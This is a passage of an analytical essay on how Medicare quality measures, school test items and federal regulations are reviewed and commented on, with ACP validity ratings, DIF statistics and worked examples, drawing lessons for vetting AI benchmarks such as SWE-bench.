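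1. A developer writes and tests the measure. According to CMS's *Technical Expert Panels* (2023), developers ask a panel of experts for advice at every stage.
2. The developer submits the measure to CMS by about May. CMS staff pick candidates over the summer, other parts of the government review the list, and CMS publishes it by 1 December.
3. The public can comment twice, the first time for about three weeks. Meanwhile, committees of about 60 people each, including patients, doctors, hospitals, insurers and researchers, discuss the candidates. Some of the members then vote on whether Medicare should use them, and their recommendations are due by 1 February.
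4. CMS proposes the measures it wants in a draft regulation and adopts them when it makes the regulation final.

Endorsement is separate and can happen before, during or shortly after these steps. Battelle, a research organisation, took it over from the National Quality Forum (NQF) in 2023. The endorsing body judges a measure's importance, reliability, validity, feasibility and usefulness. The committees in step 3 mostly consider whether a measure suits a particular Medicare programme, and leave the scientific assessment to the endorsing body. But CMS (2022) encourages endorsement and does not require it, so Medicare can adopt a measure that no outside body has formally judged to be valid.

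The comments come mainly from organisations. Battelle (2025) counted 239 written and 51 spoken comments in the 2024 review of candidate measures. Professional organisations supplied 234 of the 290, and patients or their representatives supplied 56.

Battelle also takes comments on its own rules for reviewing measures. NAACOS (2026), an association of groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for patients' care and its cost, commented on a draft of these rules in June 2026. It complained that the published summary of changes left out several changes to the guidance on judging measures. Commenters could have found these only by comparing the old and new documents.

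### What the doctors' committee found

The American College of Physicians (ACP) is a professional association for internal medicine specialists. In April 2018, Catherine MacLean and colleagues on its Performance Measurement Committee published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* their ratings of 86 measures. All the measures came from Medicare's main payment scheme for doctors, the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), and applied to general internal medicine outside hospitals.

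The committee adapted a method that RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed for weighing the benefits and harms of a medical treatment. ACP's *Performance Measure Review* describes a nine-point scale used to rate each measure in five areas: importance, appropriate care, clinical evidence, exact specifications, and whether doctors can feasibly apply it. MDedge's *Doctors call for a pause to rethink MIPS measures* reports that the committee rated 32 measures valid (37 percent), 30 not valid (35 percent) and 24 of uncertain validity (28 percent).

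Of the 30 that failed, 19 did so because too little evidence supported them. Healthcare Innovation's *ACP Study* (2018) cites a measure requiring doctors to screen every patient aged 65 or over for abuse with a set questionnaire and to write a follow-up plan. The government's expert panel on preventive care had found insufficient evidence that routine screening helps. The measure may accurately record whether a doctor completed the questionnaire, but completing more questionnaires may not make patients safer, and checking individual records would not reveal this problem.

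### Endorsed and unendorsed measures

MacLean and colleagues also reported results separately for measures endorsed by NQF and measures developed by the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a nonprofit. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Measures | Valid | Not valid | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed by NCQA | 59% | 7% | 34% |
| Endorsed by NQF | 48% | 22% | 30% |
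| Neither | 27% | 49% | 24% |

The share of measures rated valid was 21 percentage points higher among those NQF had endorsed, as supporters of formal review would hope, but that estimate is not very precise. The percentages imply that NQF had endorsed roughly half of the 86 measures. If we treat the 86 as a sample of the measures that people might write, the gap has a margin of error of about 20 points.

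Even a precise estimate of the gap would be weak evidence about public comment, which was only one part of endorsement. A guide from CMS describes how the process worked when NQF ran it. Developers submitted test data on a long form, a panel of methods experts could question them, a standing committee judged the measure, the public commented, and a further committee considered whether to approve it. Developers attended the meetings to defend their measures and might have to change them. Any of these steps could have produced the advantage.

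Developers also chose which measures to submit. A developer with little evidence for a measure had good reason to avoid a committee that would ask for evidence, especially as Medicare might use the measure anyway. Endorsed measures could therefore have been better from the start, even if the review changed nothing.

NCQA's measures did best of all, which suggests another explanation, but the table does not show whether this was because of NCQA's expertise, its testing or its consultations. The groups in the table also overlap, since NQF could endorse a measure that NCQA had developed, so some of the endorsed measures' advantage may be due to NCQA's skill as a developer.

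The NQF and ACP reviews also used similar criteria, including importance, evidence and feasibility, so some agreement was likely. Neither compared the health of patients whose doctors scored high and low. ACP's members have to report the measures and might welcome fewer of them, but this is equally true of endorsed and unendorsed measures, so it is less of a problem for comparing the two groups than for the overall result.

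The strongest of the four grades of evidence for a consultation is a comparison between a measure that went through the process and a similar one that did not. This study is a rough version of that comparison, because it uses expert ratings instead of an outside criterion and has no random assignment. To isolate the effect of comment, a committee could use ACP's method to rate each measure's drafts from before and after public comment, without knowing which was which.

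The endorsed measures also did rather poorly in absolute terms. By ACP's standard, fewer than half were valid and more than a fifth were not valid, even though they had been through a process with more stages and more people than any AI benchmark has.

### Later ratings, and a second panel

ACP has kept rating measures. ACP (2018) judged nine of 18 measures in the 2019 version of MIPS to be valid. It later accepted three of six measures for managing pain (Anesthesiology News, *ACP Finds Few Performance Measures for Assessing Physicians Managing Pain*, 2025) and one of six for osteoporosis (Healthcare Innovation, *Review Finds Only One of Six Osteoporosis Quality Measures Valid*). The committee looked at different subjects each time, so these numbers do not form a trend, but they suggest that the first result was not peculiar to one set of measures.

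ConsultantLive reports that in October 2025, ACP supported only one of five measures for colorectal cancer screening and follow-up. The supported measure counts hospital visits in the week after a colonoscopy. ACP's earlier review had rated as valid a measure of how many patients were screened. If that measure was among the five, ACP no longer supported it. ACP had updated its screening guidance between the two reviews, and a measure can become less valid when medical advice changes, even if the measure itself stays the same.

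Drabkin, Adler and colleagues tested a different set of criteria in *Clinical Quality Measures* (2022). A small group of family doctors met three times, for eight hours in total, and rated 24 measures that Massachusetts was considering for incentive schemes. They found 15 appropriate, six not appropriate, and three appropriate only for judging a whole health system. ACP had rated ten of the 24:

| ACP's rating | Appropriate, according to Drabkin and colleagues | Not appropriate |
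|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5 | 1 |
| Uncertain | 2 | 2 |
| Not valid | 0 | 0 |

The family doctors rejected only one measure that ACP rated valid, which counts how many women aged 50 to 74 have had a mammogram. They objected that it penalises doctors who explain the test's benefits and harms to patients who then reasonably decline it. Respect for patients' choices was one of their ten criteria, and ACP's method gave it less emphasis. The disagreement is partly about what good care is, so more evidence about mammograms might not settle it. AI benchmarks raise similar questions, such as whether a chatbot that refuses a borderline request has done well. Careful people can disagree about this, and checking the answer key more closely will not resolve their disagreement.

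Other faults on the family doctors' list were more like the bugs in coding benchmarks. One measure gives credit for starting treatment for drug dependence only if a different clinician starts it or it begins on a later day. A family doctor who starts treatment at once gets no credit, although that may be the best care. SWE-bench's tests similarly rejected working programs because a function had an unexpected name.

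The blood pressure measure has a similar problem because it includes very old patients, for whom aggressive treatment can be dangerous. Suppose 40 of the doctor's 200 patients are over 80, and the doctor deliberately treats them gently. Of those 40, 16 are below the limit, compared with 134 of the other 160. The doctor scores 75 percent with the oldest patients included and 84 percent without them, so the measure penalises a sensible decision.

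The family doctors found these faults by reading and discussing the specifications. They had at most 20 minutes per measure, but they treat such patients every day, and a quality measure is short enough to read in full. The reviewers of SWE-bench and FrontierMath had a harder job because they had to imagine other correct solutions to each problem. The family doctors reached their verdicts through open discussion until everyone agreed, unlike ACP's nine-point ratings, and this can hide how much people disagreed at first.

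An overall score can be unsound even when every measure in it is sound. According to *Association Between the Physician Quality Score in the Merit-Based Incentive Payment System*, a study of doctors' scores and hospital performance, doctors in the payment system's first year could report any six of 271 measures. They could pick the six on which they did best, much as AI developers can in their release tables, and endorsing all 271 measures would not have prevented this.

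### How school tests look for unfair questions

Makers of school and licensing tests have long combined human review with statistics. Before a test is used, a panel checks the questions for anything that might put some groups at an unfair disadvantage, such as a maths problem that assumes knowledge of a particular sport. Once enough people have taken the test, statisticians look for *differential item functioning* (DIF), in which equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly.

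In an invented example, 180 pupils who grew up in the United States (group A) and 180 who recently arrived (group B) take a maths test. The test includes a plain question about averages and another about baseball averages. To compare pupils of similar ability, a statistician sorts them into bands by total score. Group A does equally well on both questions.

| | Group A, either question | Group B, plain question | Group B, baseball question |
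|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 24 of 60 (40%) | 48 of 120 (40%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| High scorers | 96 of 120 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| All pupils | 120 of 180 (67%) | 96 of 180 (53%) | 70 of 180 (39%) |

On the plain question, group B is 13 points behind overall, but only because more of its pupils are low scorers. Pupils with similar scores do equally well in both groups, so the question shows no DIF. On the baseball question, group B does worse among both low and high scorers. The tutorial *Checking Equity* reports real data in which two groups' total scores differed significantly although the items were not biased.

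A common way to measure DIF is the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which combines the comparisons from all the score bands:

odds ratio = Σ(A right × B wrong / N) / Σ(A wrong × B right / N)

N is the number of pupils in the band. For the baseball question, the low band contributes 24 × 90 / 180 = 12 to the top and 36 × 30 / 180 = 6 to the bottom. The high band contributes about 10.7 and 5.3. The ratio is 22.7 / 11.3 = 2, so a group A pupil has twice the odds of answering correctly as an equally able group B pupil.

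Statisticians often use the natural logarithm of this ratio, measured in logits, which here is 0.69 with a margin of error of about 0.5. *The Identification and Interpretation of Item Bias* suggests treating a shift of half a logit as conspicuous. A shift of that size would raise a pupil's chance of success from 50 to 62 percent.

A large DIF value is a reason to review an item, but it does not prove that the item is unfair. A geometry question may be harder for one group because their schools have not taught geometry yet, and a geometry test should detect that. The method can also miss bias that affects the whole test. If every question used difficult English, group B's pupils would get total scores that were too low. The statistician would then match them with weaker pupils from group A, and the individual items could look fair.

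### What reviewers can see in an item

Panels and statistical analyses may flag different items because they check for different things. A reviewer may object to an item that relies on an offensive stereotype even if every group answers it equally well. Other items look harmless but turn out to be harder for one group. Some researchers argue that reviewers can judge whether an item is fair but not whether it is statistically biased.

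*Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees* reports a direct test of reviewers' accuracy. After training, 39 reviewers examined 75 test items whose flaws the researchers already knew. The reviewers looked for eight kinds of cultural flaw, such as unfairly favouring boys or girls, and eight kinds of technical flaw, such as factual errors. They were more accurate on the cultural flaws.

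This result is discouraging for AI benchmarks, where most of the problems have come from wrong answers and faulty checks. The researchers classified the flaws themselves, so the study measures agreement with their judgement and does not show whether reviewers can predict DIF. But it does show how to measure a review's accuracy. Epoch AI could have put deliberate errors in some of the problems it gave its FrontierMath reviewers to learn how many errors they were missing.

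### Whose comments change the rules

Most research on public comment is about US federal regulations, which agencies usually have to open for comment. Researchers can compare the draft, the comments and the final text to see which commenters got what they asked for.

Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Comments from businesses had an important influence on the final rules, but those from other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. Yackee and Yackee concluded that comment periods had not made rulemaking as democratic as some scholars had claimed.

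Later studies suggest that resources and connections help. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) analysed about 2,000 comments and argue that interest groups do exceptionally well when they hire former agency officials as lobbyists, because they know how the agency works. More encouragingly, Dwidar reports in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* that coalitions of different kinds of organisations succeed in changing rules. An agency may reasonably take more notice when a company and a consumer group ask for the same thing.

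Some influence never appears in the public comments. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee, 2014) examines private conversations between lobbyists and officials before a draft exists, when a group can try to shape the draft or keep a subject off the agenda. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) covers more than 1,500 rules that the White House budget office reviewed, a separate stage from public comment. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This is a correlation, and businesses may choose to lobby on rules that are likely to change anyway.

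The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* takes the harshest view. It calls the belief that everyone has an effective say "completely fictional" and blames the process for long delays. Other scholars, including the Yackees, have questioned how serious the delays are.

These studies measure whether a rule moved toward what a commenter wanted, which can make the rule better or worse, so they don't show that comments make rules worse. Companies often know the most about a rule's technical details, and an agency that follows their advice may be correcting real mistakes. On the four grades, the studies provide a good deal of evidence of the first kind, that somebody listened, and none about validity.

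### What carries over to AI benchmarks

The same pattern of influence would probably appear in a consultation on AI benchmarks, where developers would be the regulated businesses, with the staff, data and motive to write detailed comments. NIST's drafts on AI testing drew comments from civil rights groups as well as researchers, but a volunteer group can rarely rerun a benchmark to support its case. A benchmark maker could reduce the imbalance by publishing every comment and paying a few independent experts to respond. It should also list every change to the draft, including changes to the scoring rules, so that nobody has to search for them as NAACOS did.

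The health-care review timetable is too slow for AI benchmarks. A developer who submits a measure in May gets the committees' recommendation around the following February, and CMS proposes a rule some months later. After SWE-bench Pro was released, the best score rose from 23 to 80 percent in about the time a health measure takes to go from submission to the committees' vote. Endorsed health measures normally come up for another full review every five years, which is longer than most AI benchmarks stay useful.

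Public comment is a small part of that delay. Most of the time goes on selecting candidates, internal government review and the timetable for regulations. The first comment round for Medicare's measures lasts about three weeks, which a benchmark maker could fit in before release. Benchmark makers could also review the longer-lasting parts of a benchmark separately from its individual items. A definition of "software engineering ability" or a rule for when a test is too strict can serve several generations of benchmarks, so a slow, open review of it might be worthwhile. The individual items don't last as long and need a faster check by paid experts.

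Health-care quality measures also need less secrecy than AI benchmarks. CMS can publish every detail of a blood pressure measure because it wants doctors to know what it expects of them. Drabkin and colleagues point out that doctors can still game the measure, for instance by adjusting a reading just over the limit. But the measure does not stop working just because doctors have read it, whereas publishing an AI benchmark's items exposes the benchmark to contamination.

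DIF analysis carries over only in part. It could help find contamination if older and newer models were treated as the two groups. If a published item is much easier for newer models than for older ones with the same overall score, the newer ones may have seen the answer. But a school test may have thousands of test-takers, while the large comparison of benchmarks by Desai and colleagues had 53 models. With 26 models in each group and even odds of success, the margin of error for a single item is about 1.1 logits, so a half-logit shift would not be detectable. Running each model more often would not help much, because it would not add different models. The method could detect only very large differences, or a pattern across many items.

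ACP's approach would be the easiest to copy. A group of users, such as hospitals that buy AI systems or software companies that use coding agents, could pick the benchmarks that suppliers quote to them and rate each one by a published method. They would not need the benchmark makers' permission, at least where the items are public. Epoch AI's "Flawed" label for SWE-bench Verified is a small step in this direction. A fuller rating would give the reasons, the raters' disagreements, and a date after which nobody should rely on it without a new check.
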